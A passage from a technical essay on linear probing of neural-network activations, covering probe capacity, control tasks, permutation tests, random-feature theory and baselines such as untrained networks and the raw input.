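$$m \le \frac{R^2}{\gamma^2}.$$

With a gap of one twentieth of $R$, a probe can produce every labeling of at most 400 points, even in a layer of width 4,096. Penalizing large weights favors a wider gap, because the gap is $1/\lVert w \rVert$ if the nearest points must have scores of at least 1 in absolute value.

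For ridge regression there is a standard formula for the number of weights that the penalty leaves in effective use:

$$\mathrm{df}(\lambda) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{s_j}{s_j + \lambda},$$

where $s_j$ is the variance of the activations along their $j$-th principal component (the components are perpendicular directions, ordered by variance). Take 10,000 examples in a layer of width 4,096, with variance 1 along 100 components and 0.01 along the other 3,996. At $\lambda = 0.001$ the probe has about 3,730 effective weights. At $\lambda = 1$ it has about 90. Two papers can both report "a ridge probe on 4,096 dimensions" and differ fortyfold in capacity. The strength of the penalty should come from data that play no part in the final score, as in the nested cross-validation of Mehrafarin and Konstas, who tried eight strengths on the training folds alone.

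Projection limits capacity more directly. A probe on the first 50 principal components has 50 weights and an offset, however wide the layer is. *H-Probes* (2026), which looks for tree structures in language models, found that its probes on a 14-billion-parameter model improved as the number of components rose to 50. Hewitt and Liang's rank-10 probe instead learns its ten dimensions from the labels. It has 10 × (45 + 1,024) = 10,690 weights, compared with 46,080 for the full-rank probe, and scored only 0.2 points lower on the real tags.

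With independent labels, more training examples per weight make it harder for a probe to score well by fitting noise. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites overfitting as one reason for its trouble with a probe that had 2,625 training cases and 5,376 dimensions. In a follow-up, the score on one of its check measures rose from 0.394 to 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 cases to 852. But when words recur, more text also makes it easier to score well by memorizing them. Hewitt and Liang could raise selectivity on parts of speech by training on fewer sentences.

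### Splits by group and permutation tests

Many probing data sets are built from templates, which are sentence patterns with a slot for a changing word. If all sentences from one template have the same label, and a random split puts some of them in the training set and some in the test set, a probe can use the template to predict the label it learned in training. Keeping all sentences from a template in the same set prevents this. Mehrafarin and Konstas similarly split by question, because one question yields about 185 closely related hidden states in Llama. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026), on models that control robots, splits by whole episodes instead of single video frames. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) leaves out whole types of scenario, which is close to a test of transfer.

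A group split rules out only the shortcut that defines the groups. Wang and colleagues probed for whether a coming verb should be singular or plural, and made sure that no sentence beginning appeared in both the training and held-out sets. A simple lookup based on the last word before the verb still reached 84.7% accuracy, compared with 66.9% for always guessing the more common answer. A probe with 86% accuracy would beat constant guessing by about 19 percentage points, but the lookup by only 1.3.

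A permutation test estimates how often a result as good as the real one would occur if the labels had no relation to the activations. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the whole procedure, including any choice of layer or penalty, and records the accuracy. After $B$ shuffles, of which $b$ do at least as well as the real labels, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}.$$

*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) used only 80 items to predict which of ten shapes went with a noun. Accuracy was 99.2% with the real labels and averaged 11.5% over 100 shuffles of the labels. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, just under 0.01.

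The shuffle has to preserve how the labels are grouped. If labels are assigned by template, shuffling them sentence by sentence destroys the template shortcut along with the property, so the real probe will look good by comparison even if it only detects templates. *Refit the Probe* (2026) handles this by moving the labels of a whole sequence together. Its control probes then did no better than guessing from position, while most of the real probes were close to 100% accurate.

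Even a correct permutation test cannot identify the property that a probe has found, because shuffling the labels breaks every link between labels and activations, including spurious ones. If correct answers happened to be shorter, a probe that detected only length would also fall to chance accuracy with shuffled labels. The medical study's shuffled-label test therefore cannot show, as the study concludes, that its probes respond to correctness and not to spurious structure.

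### A worked report

The numbers in this example are again invented. A researcher has 6,000 sentences, 20 from each of 300 templates, and each template is either favorable or unfavorable. The sentences use 400 nouns, which recur across templates. The researcher trains on 240 templates (4,800 sentences), tests on the other 60 (1,200 sentences), and builds a control task by giving each noun a random label.

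| | Full width | 50 principal components |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, with offset | 4,097 | 51 |
| Training examples | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Training accuracy | 100% | 93% |
| Held-out accuracy | 92% | 91% |
| Control accuracy | 84% | 61% |
| Selectivity | 8 points | 30 points |

At full width, perfect training accuracy is not evidence of linear encoding, because 4,800 examples are well below the probe's capacity of about 8,200. Control accuracy is high for a similar reason, because with 4,097 weights the probe can give each of the 400 nouns its own label. With 50 components, the probe has only 51 weights and a capacity of 102, so it mostly can't do this, yet held-out accuracy drops by only one point. The 50-component result is therefore better evidence of linear encoding.

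The uncertainty in a probe's accuracy depends on what counts as one observation. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports a Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, for every probe accuracy. If a probe correctly classifies 91% of 1,200 independent sentences, the 95% interval runs from about 89% to 92%. If it tends to get sentences from the same template right or wrong together, there may be little more than 60 independent observations, and the interval widens to 81–96%. The researcher also shuffles the labels among the templates 999 times, never reaches 91% accuracy, and reports $p = 0.001$.

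### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks are unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table with no learned weights, so selectivity favors probes that memorize poorly, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language. Their deeper objection is that a probe estimates how much information the activations contain about a property, and the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. On this view, finding a property in the activations is no different from learning to predict it.

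Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction. They write the probe's expected loss as

$$H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label, $I(T;R)$ the information that the activations carry about it, and the last term the gap between the true probabilities $p$ and the probe's predictions $q$. A low loss can come from informative activations or from a probe that fits well. They also argue that control tasks and the alternative that Pimentel and colleagues propose, which replaces the activations instead of the labels, should select nearly the same probes. Their experiments support this poorly, with rank correlations of only 0.09 to 0.16 between the two criteria.

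The argument about information does not address linear encoding. Pimentel and colleagues themselves show that, under a mild assumption, a model's activations contain exactly as much information about a property as the sentence does. Linear encoding concerns the form of that information, so it is reasonable to use only linear probes and to check what they can memorize.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, and questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for such a score. Activations that make words easy to identify also make any labeling of those words easy to learn, so accuracy on random tags depends on the layer as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang found that a probe on ELMo's second layer was more selective than one on its first (31.4 against 26.0), though slightly less accurate, and suggested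 that word identity is harder to read from the second layer. Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing probes on the same layer.

If a probe passes all these checks, the activations have a real statistical relation to the property, or to something correlated with it in the data, and a weighted sum can use that relation to predict the property in new examples of the same kind. Sentiment has no fixed direction in the toy layer with English and French reviews, but the probe there could still pass every check because two weights and an offset can memorize very little.

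## Why random nonlinear features make many functions linearly readable

An untrained layer can also give a probe a real statistical relation to use, one that extends to new inputs and doesn't depend on memorizing. The simplest case needs only one hidden unit. Many networks pass weighted sums of their inputs through the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(0, t)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For two yes-or-no variables $a$ and $b$, coded as 0 and 1,

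$$\mathrm{XOR}(a,b) = a + b - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1).$$

If both variables are 0, the unit outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$ and the sum is 0. If exactly one of them is 1, the unit outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(0) = 0$ and the sum is 1. If both are 1, the unit outputs 1 and the sum is $2 - 2 = 0$. No line can separate XOR's two classes in the plane of $a$ and $b$, but the unit adds a third coordinate that moves the corner (1, 1) out of the plane, so a flat boundary can separate the classes.

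Someone chose the weights of this unit to produce XOR, but random weights work nearly as well. On the four corners of the square, every function of $a$ and $b$ has the form $\alpha + \beta a + \gamma b + \kappa ab$, where

$$\kappa = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0).$$

XOR has $\kappa = -2$, while any weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ has $\kappa = 0$. A linear readout of $a$ and $b$ lacks only the product $ab$, which any unit with a nonzero $\kappa$ can supply. A random unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 a + w_2 b + c)$ has a nonzero $\kappa$, with probability 1, if it is active at some corners and inactive at others. If the two weights and the bias $c$ are independent standard normal numbers, about 45% of units meet this condition, and fewer than one in 100,000 layers of 20 such units would contain none that do.

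Take the unit $u = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.8a - 0.5b + 0.2)$, which nobody would choose for computing XOR. Its outputs at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are 0.2, 1.0, 0 and 0.5, so $\kappa = -0.3$. Solving for the product gives

$$\mathrm{XOR}(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(-4 - 13a + 7b + 20u),$$

which is correct at all four corners. The readout needs larger weights than the designed one because the unit contains only a little of the product. If the probe can read only random units, and not $a$ and $b$ themselves, it needs three units whose outputs at the four corners are linearly independent of one another and of a constant. Three weights and an offset can then match any four values, so all 16 labelings of the corners are readable.

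### Random features and kernels

With more inputs, a random unit contains a little of many different functions, and a wide layer lets a probe combine them. Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, worked out how this happens, though their aim was to save computing time. A kernel machine predicts by comparing an input with the training examples:

$$f(x) = \sum_i c_i\, k(x_i, x).$$

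The kernel $k$ measures similarity. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y) = e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2}$, which is 1 for identical inputs and falls toward 0 as they move apart. Each prediction requires comparing the input with many of the stored examples, which is slow for large data sets.

Rahimi and Recht replaced the comparisons with a layer of $d$ random cosines,

$$\varphi_j(x) = \sqrt{2/d}\,\cos(\omega_j \cdot x + b_j).$$

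For the Gaussian kernel, they draw each weight vector $\omega_j$ from a standard normal distribution and each $b_j$ uniformly from $[0, 2\pi]$. Each feature is a hidden unit with random weights and a cosine in place of the ReLU. To see what the layer does to similarities, multiply one unit's outputs for two inputs:

$$2\cos(\omega\cdot x + b)\cos(\omega\cdot y + b) = \cos\big(\omega\cdot(x-y)\big) + \cos\big(\omega\cdot(x+y) + 2b\big).$$

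The last term averages to zero over $b$, and the average of the other term over $\omega$ is $e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2}$. The inner product $\varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(y)$ is a mean of $d$ independent terms of this kind, so it converges to the kernel as the layer gets wider. By Bochner's theorem, every continuous, suitably scaled kernel that depends only on $x - y$ has a distribution of $\omega$ that produces it in the same way.

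The convergence is fast. If the map has one cosine and one sine for each of $D$ random directions, the chance that its approximation of the kernel is off by $\varepsilon$ or more on a given pair of inputs is at most $2e^{-D\varepsilon^2/2}$. At $d = 4096$, which means 2,048 directions, the chance of an error of 0.1 or more is below one in 10,000. Rahimi and Recht prove that the number of features has to grow only about in proportion to the number of input dimensions to keep the error small for all pairs in a bounded region at once.

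This gives the probe its readout. Replacing the kernel by the inner product turns the kernel machine into a weighted sum of features:

$$f(x) \approx \sum_i c_i\, \varphi(x_i)\cdot\varphi(x) = w\cdot\varphi(x), \qquad w = \sum_i c_i\,\varphi(x_i).$$

If the inner products are within $\varepsilon$ of the kernel, the readout is within $\varepsilon \sum_i |c_i|$ of $f$. The kernel's function space consists of all such sums and their limits, so every function in it has a linear readout from a wide enough random layer. For the Gaussian kernel, these functions can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region arbitrarily well. Since $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$, doubling $\sum_i |c_i|$ requires about four times as many features for the same accuracy. The same reasoning applies to random ReLU units, which have their own kernel.

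Cover's theorem counts the linearly separable labelings of a fixed set of points, so it doesn't show that a readout will generalize to new points. The kernel argument is about approximating a function over a region of inputs, so the readout is also accurate on held-out examples from that region. A probe on random features can therefore reach high held-out accuracy if the label is a suitable function of the input, whereas a probe trained on random labels can't. A permutation test would not detect the problem, because the activations and the labels really are related.

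Kutluozen and colleagues restate the result for probes. If the variables of interest lie in the kernel's function space, then for any error tolerance, a wide enough random map almost certainly has a linear readout that recovers them within that tolerance. The proposition doesn't give the required width, but about 100 random units were enough in their simulation with two variables.

Rahimi and Recht's experiments were in effect linear probes on random layers, and the results depended heavily on the task. On the Adult data set, with 32,000 examples and 123 input dimensions, ridge regression on random cosines with $D = 500$ misclassified 14.9% of test examples, against 15.1% for an exact kernel machine. On forest cover data, with only 54 input dimensions, the cosines misclassified 11.6% even with $D = 5000$, while the exact machine misclassified 2.2%. Features that record which cell of a randomly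 placed grid an input falls into also reached 2.2%. Rahimi and Recht attribute the difference to memorization, because the forest task depends on which examples lie close together, and grid cells preserve that information better than cosines do. The functions that are linearly readable from a random layer therefore depend on its nonlinearity as well as its width.

### Separating two classes with random ReLU layers

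A probe for a yes-or-no property only needs to separate two classes. In *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks*, Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues (2021) proved that two random ReLU layers can make two classes linearly separable if both lie in a ball of radius 1 and are at least $\delta$ apart. The classes can otherwise have any shape, and either can consist of many disconnected pieces. The layers have Gaussian weights, and their biases are drawn uniformly from a sufficiently long interval.

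If the classes are finite and separated by a distance $\delta$, the first layer needs a width that grows like $\delta^{-8}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and only logarithmically with the number of points. The second layer's width grows as a power of the number of points. The exponent grows polynomially as $\delta$ shrinks and includes a factor of $\delta^{-8}$, so halving the distance multiplies that factor by 256. Dirksen and colleagues expect that better proofs could reduce the required width, because other work shows that networks can memorize arbitrary labels with a width roughly proportional to the number of points.

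For infinite classes, the cost depends on the complexity of the data, which they measure by the Gaussian mean width

$$w(X) = \mathbb{E}_g\Big[\sup_{x \in X} g\cdot x\Big].$$

This is the average, over random Gaussian vectors $g$, of how far the set $X$ extends along $g$. It is about $\sqrt{n}$ for the unit ball in $n$ dimensions, and at most about $\sqrt{k}$ for data in a $k$-dimensional slice of that ball. The width of the second layer is exponential in the square of this quantity, so it is exponential in $n$ for unstructured data but only in $k$ for data in the subspace. Data in a union of such subspaces needs a layer only slightly wider, unless there are exponentially many subspaces. If each class instead consists of full-dimensional balls of radius $r$, the layer width is exponential in $r^2 n$, so it stays moderate only if $r$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

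Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun (2022) prove in *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable* that one random layer is enough to make two classes linearly separable, and their proof shows why the layer's weights don't have to be designed. A ReLU unit with a weight vector of length 1 outputs an input's distance from a hyperplane if the input lies on the positive side, and zero otherwise. We can order the points of both classes by their distance from the origin. For every point, there is a unit that is active on it and inactive on all points of the other class that are no farther from the origin. We then set the readout weights one at a time, starting with the innermost point, and make each weight large enough to put that unit's point on the correct side. Earlier points stay on the correct side because the new unit outputs zero on those of the other class and can only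 push those of the same class in the right direction.

A random unit meets the requirement for a given point with some small probability of at least $p$. A layer of width $\log(N/\eta)/p$ then contains a suitable unit for every one of $N$ points with probability at least $1 - \eta$. The surplus units do no harm, since the probe can give them zero weight. For data in a ball of radius $R$ in $n$ dimensions, with weight vectors of length 1 and biases uniform on $[-\lambda, \lambda]$ for some $\lambda \ge R$,

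$$p = \frac{R}{8(n-1)\lambda}\left(\frac{\delta^2}{8R^2}\right)^{n}.$$

With $R = \lambda = \delta = 1$, a thousand points and $\eta = 0.01$, the formula gives a sufficient width of about 94,000 units in three dimensions and about 890 billion in ten. Halving $\delta$ multiplies the width by $4^n$. Far fewer units may be enough, but the theorem doesn't explain why a probe succeeds in a layer of width 4,096. A further theorem replaces the exponent $n$ with a quantity that depends on $\delta$ and the squared Gaussian width of the data. Ghosal and colleagues present this as an escape from the curse of dimensionality, which it is for structured data, but for unstructured data the squared Gaussian width is itself about $n$.

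The theorems guarantee only a tiny margin, the gap between the boundary and the nearest point. In the readout just described, each new weight may have to outweigh everything the earlier units contribute, so the weights can grow exponentially with the number of points and the margin can shrink exponentially. For ten points in three dimensions, again with $R = \delta = 1$, the guaranteed margin is about $8 \times 10^{-18}$. Dirksen and colleagues' margin likewise shrinks at the rate at which their second layer widens. The actual margin may be much larger, but a penalized probe needs a usable margin, and these theorems don't guarantee one. They show that separability is possible for nearly all pairs of classes without any training, which is a reason to distrust it as evidence, but not that a probe of ordinary size would find the boundary. *Emergent Linear Separability of Unseen Data Points in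 High-dimensional Last-Layer Feature Space* reports a similar effect of width in trained networks, where familiar and unfamiliar inputs become linearly separable once the last layer is wide enough.

### The width that a smooth function needs

Upper bounds alone can't show that any function is hard to read. Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, found bounds in both directions. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, which means that moving the input by some distance changes the function by at most $L$ times that distance. Inputs are uniform on the cube $[-1,1]^n$, and $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error of the best readout. The width needed to cover all functions with Lipschitz constant $L$ is

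$$\exp\left(\Theta\left(\min\left\{\frac{L^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\Big(\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{L^2}+2\Big),\; n\log\Big(\frac{L^2}{\varepsilon^2 n}+2\Big)\right\}\right)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides constant factors. For a fixed ratio $L/\varepsilon$, the width grows only as a power of $n$, with an exponent of order $L^2/\varepsilon^2$. Halving the permitted error, or doubling the steepness of the function, quadruples that exponent. Once $L^2/\varepsilon^2$ is as large as $n$, the width is exponential in $n$.

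The proof that this width is enough starts by approximating a smooth function with a sum of low-frequency sine waves. Each wave varies along only one direction, so a mixture of ReLU units can reproduce it, and a large enough random sample of units approximates that mixture.

Hsu and colleagues count dimensions to show that much smaller widths fail. Weighted sums of $d$ features form a space of at most $d$ dimensions, whatever the features are. There are far more than $d$ sine waves with Lipschitz constant at most $L$, and they are mutually uncorrelated. A $d$-dimensional space can be close to only a small share of a much larger set of mutually uncorrelated functions, so most of the waves have no good readout. This holds however large the readout weights are.

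### One polynomial degree at a time

If the random layer is too narrow, a readout cannot accurately recover even a linear function of the input. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) considers $n$ independent standard normal inputs and a target $w^* \cdot x$, where $w^*$ has length 1. If the layer consists of at most $n/2$ random weighted sums of the inputs, then with overwhelming probability every readout misses at least a quarter of the target's variance. This is because the random weight vectors span at most half of the input dimensions and are chosen without regard to $w^*$.

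The pattern continues at higher degrees. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, take inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in $n$ dimensions, so that no direction has more variance than another. They split the target function into its best approximation by a polynomial of degree $\ell$ and a remainder. If the width lies well between $n^\ell$ and $n^{\ell+1}$, then for large $n$ the best readout reproduces the polynomial part almost perfectly and captures almost none of the remainder:

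$$\text{squared error} \approx \lVert f_{>\ell} \rVert^2 .$$

The error therefore falls in steps as the width grows. With 100 inputs, a linear readout can fit linear functions of the input at widths between about 100 and 10,000, quadratic functions as well at widths up to about a million, and so on. Counting dimensions gives roughly the same result, because there are about $n^\ell/\ell!$ products of $\ell$ different inputs, and we wouldn't expect a random layer to favor some of them over others.

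Ghorbani and colleagues tested the prediction in simulations with up to 100 inputs. The target was a simple quadratic function, the sum of squares of half the inputs minus the sum of squares of the other half. Readouts from random ReLU features did no better than always predicting the mean, although a network with on the order of $n$ well-chosen units can represent the function with small error.

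The number of training examples limits what can be learned in the same steps, even with an infinitely wide layer. With well under $n^{\ell+1}$ examples, no method based on a kernel that treats all directions alike can learn anything beyond the degree-$\ell$ part. Such a method needs on the order of $n^3$ examples to learn $x_1^3 - 3x_1$, a function of a single input, which is a million examples when $n = 100$. Within its step, ridge regression with a penalty near zero does about as well as possible. A probe can therefore fit its training set almost exactly and still predict the low-degree part correctly on new inputs, which is a further reason to doubt the blanket warning on 37steps against spaces with more dimensions than examples.

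Some functions can't be read out linearly at any width because of the shape of the nonlinearity. Without a bias, a ReLU unit is the sum of a linear function and an even one, $\max(t, 0) = t/2 + |t|/2$. Suppose that three inputs independently take the values 1 and −1 with equal probability. Their product changes sign when all the inputs do, so it is uncorrelated with every even function, and it is also uncorrelated with every linear function. A linear readout of the product from random ReLU units without biases would therefore have an $R^2$ of zero, even with a million units, but adding random biases removes this obstacle.

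The number of random features needed depends heavily on the assumption that no direction has more variance than another. If a layer's input varied equally in 4,096 dimensions, reading arbitrary quadratic functions of it would take about $4096^2/2$, or 8.4 million, random features. Real activations tend to vary much more in some directions than in others. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that if the data lie close to a lower-dimensional subspace, the number of features needed may depend on the dimension of that subspace instead. In 50 effective dimensions there are only 1,275 squares and products of pairs, so a random layer of width 4,096 has enough features for all of them.

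### How hard a single neuron is to read

Yehudai and Shamir's main theorem appears to show that random features can't capture even one ReLU neuron. The target is $\max(0, w^*\cdot x + b^*)$ with $n$ standard normal inputs. If a readout from $d$ random features has a squared error of at most 1/50, then

$$d \cdot \max_i |u_i| \ge \frac{e^{cn}}{200\,n^4},$$

where the $u_i$ are the readout weights and $c$ is a positive constant. Either the width or the largest weight must be exponential in $n$. The features may come from a network of any depth, as long as its first layer is a random linear map. The proof adds up ReLU neurons with the same weight vector and different biases to make a wave. Any fixed function is almost uncorrelated with a rapid wave in a random direction, so the random features can't produce the wave, and therefore can't produce all the neurons that compose it. Yehudai and Shamir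 conjectured that the condition on the weights was unnecessary. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020) proved this in *Approximate is Good Enough*, so the width alone must be exponential.

This result matters less for probing than it might seem to, because it concerns a level of precision that no one requires of a probe. The theorem requires $w^*$ to have length $n^3$. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's weights and bias by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so a squared error of 1/50 for this neuron corresponds to a squared error of $1/(50n^6)$ for the same neuron rescaled to weights of length 1. With 100 inputs, that is $2 \times 10^{-14}$.

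Ghorbani and colleagues' formula gives the error in approximating any fixed neuron with weights of length 1. The error depends only on how much of the activation function lies above degree $\ell$. For a ReLU neuron without a bias, the linear part accounts for 73% of the output's variance, and the linear and quadratic parts together account for 97%. A probe for this neuron would therefore reach an $R^2$ of about 0.97 on a random layer with well over $n^2$ features, given enough training examples, even though reading the neuron exactly is nearly impossible.

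### Parity on 2, 3 and 10 of 100 inputs

The parity of a set of inputs, each 1 or −1, is their product, so it depends on whether the number of inputs equal to −1 is even or odd. For two inputs, parity is XOR with the bits coded as 1 and −1. Unlike the ReLU neuron, parity on $k$ inputs has no lower-degree part that a probe could use to approximate it. If all combinations of inputs are equally likely, parity is uncorrelated with every function of fewer than $k$ of them.

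Parity also allows an exact count of dimensions. Different parities are mutually uncorrelated, and each has variance 1. The $R^2$ of the best readout for one parity is its squared projection onto the space that the $d$ features span. Summed over any set of mutually uncorrelated functions with variance 1, these squared projections come to at most $d$. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ parities on $k$ of $n$ inputs, so

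$$\text{average } R^2 \le \frac{d}{\binom{n}{k}} .$$

This is Kamath and colleagues' bound for squared loss, applied to parities of one size. If the distribution of the random weights does not change when the inputs are permuted, the expected $R^2$ is the same for every parity on $k$ inputs, so the bound on their average also holds for each one.

Kamath and colleagues show that the number of training examples sets a similar limit. The weight vector of a ridge probe is always a weighted sum of the training activations, so with $N$ examples its predictions lie in a space of at most $N$ dimensions, apart from the offset, however wide the layer is. With 100 inputs, the limits are:

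| Inputs in the parity | Number of such parities | Highest average $R^2$ with 4,096 features | Highest average $R^2$ with 5,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 0.83 | no limit |
| 3 | 161,700 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| 10 | $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ | $2 \times 10^{-10}$ | $3 \times 10^{-10}$ |

To reach an average $R^2$ of 0.9, a layer would need at least 4,455 features for pairs, about 146,000 for triples and 16 trillion for sets of ten. A layer of ReLU features may need more.

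If only 12 of the 100 inputs vary in the probing data, the number of random features needed drops sharply. There are then $2^{12} = 4096$ possible input combinations, and a linear readout of 4,096 linearly independent features can match any function of them, including parity on ten inputs. Data sets built from templates often vary only a few factors, so a random layer needs far fewer features for them than for natural text.

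The bounds concern squared error, but researchers usually score a yes-or-no probe by accuracy, and a readout with a low $R^2$ can still have the right sign on most inputs. Kamath and colleagues explain that they have no equally strong bound for accuracy because proving one for an explicit family of functions would also prove that certain two-layer circuits must be very large, a long-standing problem in complexity theory. For classification, they prove only that the width must grow in proportion to $n$, using a very simple family in which each label is one of the inputs. The table is therefore reliable for regression probes but only suggestive for classifiers.

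### Cheap and expensive variables

How easily a variable can be read linearly from random features depends on the layer's input, not on how complicated the variable seems to a person. In a language model, that input is the activations of the previous layer. Whether a review is favorable may be a complicated function of its letters but a nearly linear function of which words it contains, and a random layer on top of word vectors would preserve much of that linear structure. Whether a long sentence contains an even number of negations is simple to state, but it is a parity function, which is hard to read linearly from random features.

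A successful probe for a smooth or low-degree function of a few strongly varying inputs is weak evidence of anything the layer has learned, because the probe would also succeed on almost any wide random layer. The probability of success without a linear encoding, which enters the likelihood ratio, is then close to 1. By contrast, if a regression probe with 5,000 training examples reaches an $R^2$ of 0.9 for a parity on ten of 100 independently varying inputs, random features could not have produced the result. The network must have computed something very close to that parity, although the parity need not have a fixed direction.

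## Comparing with untrained networks and with the raw input

Researchers can rarely use the theorems on random features to predict how much of a probe's accuracy is independent of the network's training, because they don't know in advance how strongly a real layer's input varies in each direction or how complicated the probed property is as a function of that input. They can more easily measure it by training the same probe on an untrained network with the same architecture, or on the input itself, represented as word counts, token embeddings or pixels. If one of these probes does nearly as well as the probe on the trained network, the trained network's score is weak evidence that training produced a linear encoding.

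### Why the amount of information cannot settle the question

By the earlier result of Pimentel and colleagues, the activations contain exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does, so asking whether they contain any is the same as asking whether the sentence does. To prove the result, let $T$ be the property, $S$ the sentence and $R$ the activations for all its words. The network computes $R$ from $S$ alone, and processing cannot add information, so $I(T;S) \ge I(T;R)$. If no two sentences produce the same activations, some function recovers $S$ from $R$. That function cannot add information either, so $I(T;R) \ge I(T;S)$, and the two amounts are equal.

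They assumed that no two sentences share activations because there are countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. This makes collisions seem unlikely but does not rule them out. A network that ignored word order, for example, would give the same activations to sentences that differ only in word order. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved this assumption for decoder-only transformers, the family that includes GPT and Llama. They also showed that the last token's vector alone identifies the whole text, which matters because many probes read only that vector.

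The proof treats the squared distance between two texts' last-token vectors as a function of the network's weights. If the activation function is smooth enough (GELU is, ReLU is not), this distance is a real-analytic function, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It can't be zero everywhere, because some choice of weights makes the last position attend to a token where the texts differ and copy it. Random initialization therefore has probability zero of giving the two texts the same vector. A finite number of gradient descent steps can't give a set with no volume positive probability, so the result also holds after training.

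Nikolaou and colleagues then compared about five billion pairs of texts and found no collision in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. Their algorithm recovered the exact text of all 100 prompts they tried on GPT-2 Small, using one layer's vectors at all positions. Coarse rounding can break the property. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports some collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models with activations rounded to 4 bits, but none at 8 bits. The property also depends on restricting the inputs to real text, because transformers are not invertible for arbitrary input vectors (*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, 2026).

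The theorem covers networks at initialization, so the input, the untrained network and the trained network all contain the same information about any property of the text. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not the reason a probe fails. By the same argument, a probe's success is no evidence that training added information. The three can still differ in how hard the information is to extract. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes this point about the text itself, which has a single correct reconstruction that is difficult to compute.

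Pimentel and colleagues call this remaining difference ease of extraction, and their measurements show its effect. They trained deep nonlinear probes to predict parts of speech from multilingual BERT, which gives a word a different vector in each context, and from fastText, which always gives it the same one. BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, the probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty per tag, and the one on fastText left 0.23. If BERT's vectors identify the word, they contain at least as much information as fastText's, so the probe, trained on about 38,000 words, must have failed to extract some of it.

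Pimentel and colleagues knew of no rigorous definition of ease of extraction. A linear probe's accuracy with a stated amount of training data is a rough measure of it, and gains should be measured relative to the probe's accuracy on an untrained network's activations and on the raw input.

### What a probe can learn from the input alone

In *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), the score of a probe on a simple description of the input is called the floor, and the best score possible with the full input the ceiling. The share of the gap that the probe on the activations covers is

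$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

Garg computed floors for several well-known results. For place names, the description was a count of every string of two to four characters in the name. For Othello, it recorded which player had placed a disc on each square and when, but not which discs later moves had flipped. The ceiling for Othello is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. For places and dates, Garg set the ceiling to 1 because it could not be estimated.

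| Property | Floor | Linear probe | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of world places ($R^2$, Llama-2-70B) | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Location of New York City places ($R^2$, Llama-2-70B) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Date of entertainment works ($R^2$, Llama-2-70B) | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Othello square: black, white or empty (accuracy) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello square: mine, theirs or empty (accuracy) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

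Spelling accounts for much of the probe's score on world places, but the probe still scores well above spelling alone. On New York places it hardly does, probably because many names there contain a borough or a street number. Probes that predict a user's age, gender, education or social status from a chatbot's activations reach 94 to 98% accuracy, but word and letter counts give 92 to 98% on the same conversations, which language models had written to reveal those attributes. For true and false statements, the accuracy from wording alone depends on the data set. It is at chance for statements about cities and 99% for statements that one number is larger than another.

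The floor depends on how much the description includes. If it contains only the move number and the square's position, the Othello floor for black, white or empty drops to 0.62, and the linear probe covers a third of the gap instead of falling below the floor. A description that included the flips would contain the answer, and no probe could score above its floor. Garg therefore recommends choosing the description before looking at the probe's score, and reporting results for several descriptions of increasing detail.

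Garg's floors also use the best of several decoders, some of them nonlinear. This is stricter than necessary for testing whether the network made a property *linearly* readable. It makes little difference in the black-and-white Othello case, because a linear decoder on the same description still reaches 0.76.

Activations can add information even when their probe scores below the floor. The Llama-2-7B probe for New York places has an $R^2$ of 0.22, against a floor of 0.33, but it might succeed on places where spelling fails. Conditional probing, which Garg discusses as an alternative, can detect this by training one probe on the description alone and another on the description and activations together. The difference between their scores measures what the activations add.

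### What a probe can read from an untrained network

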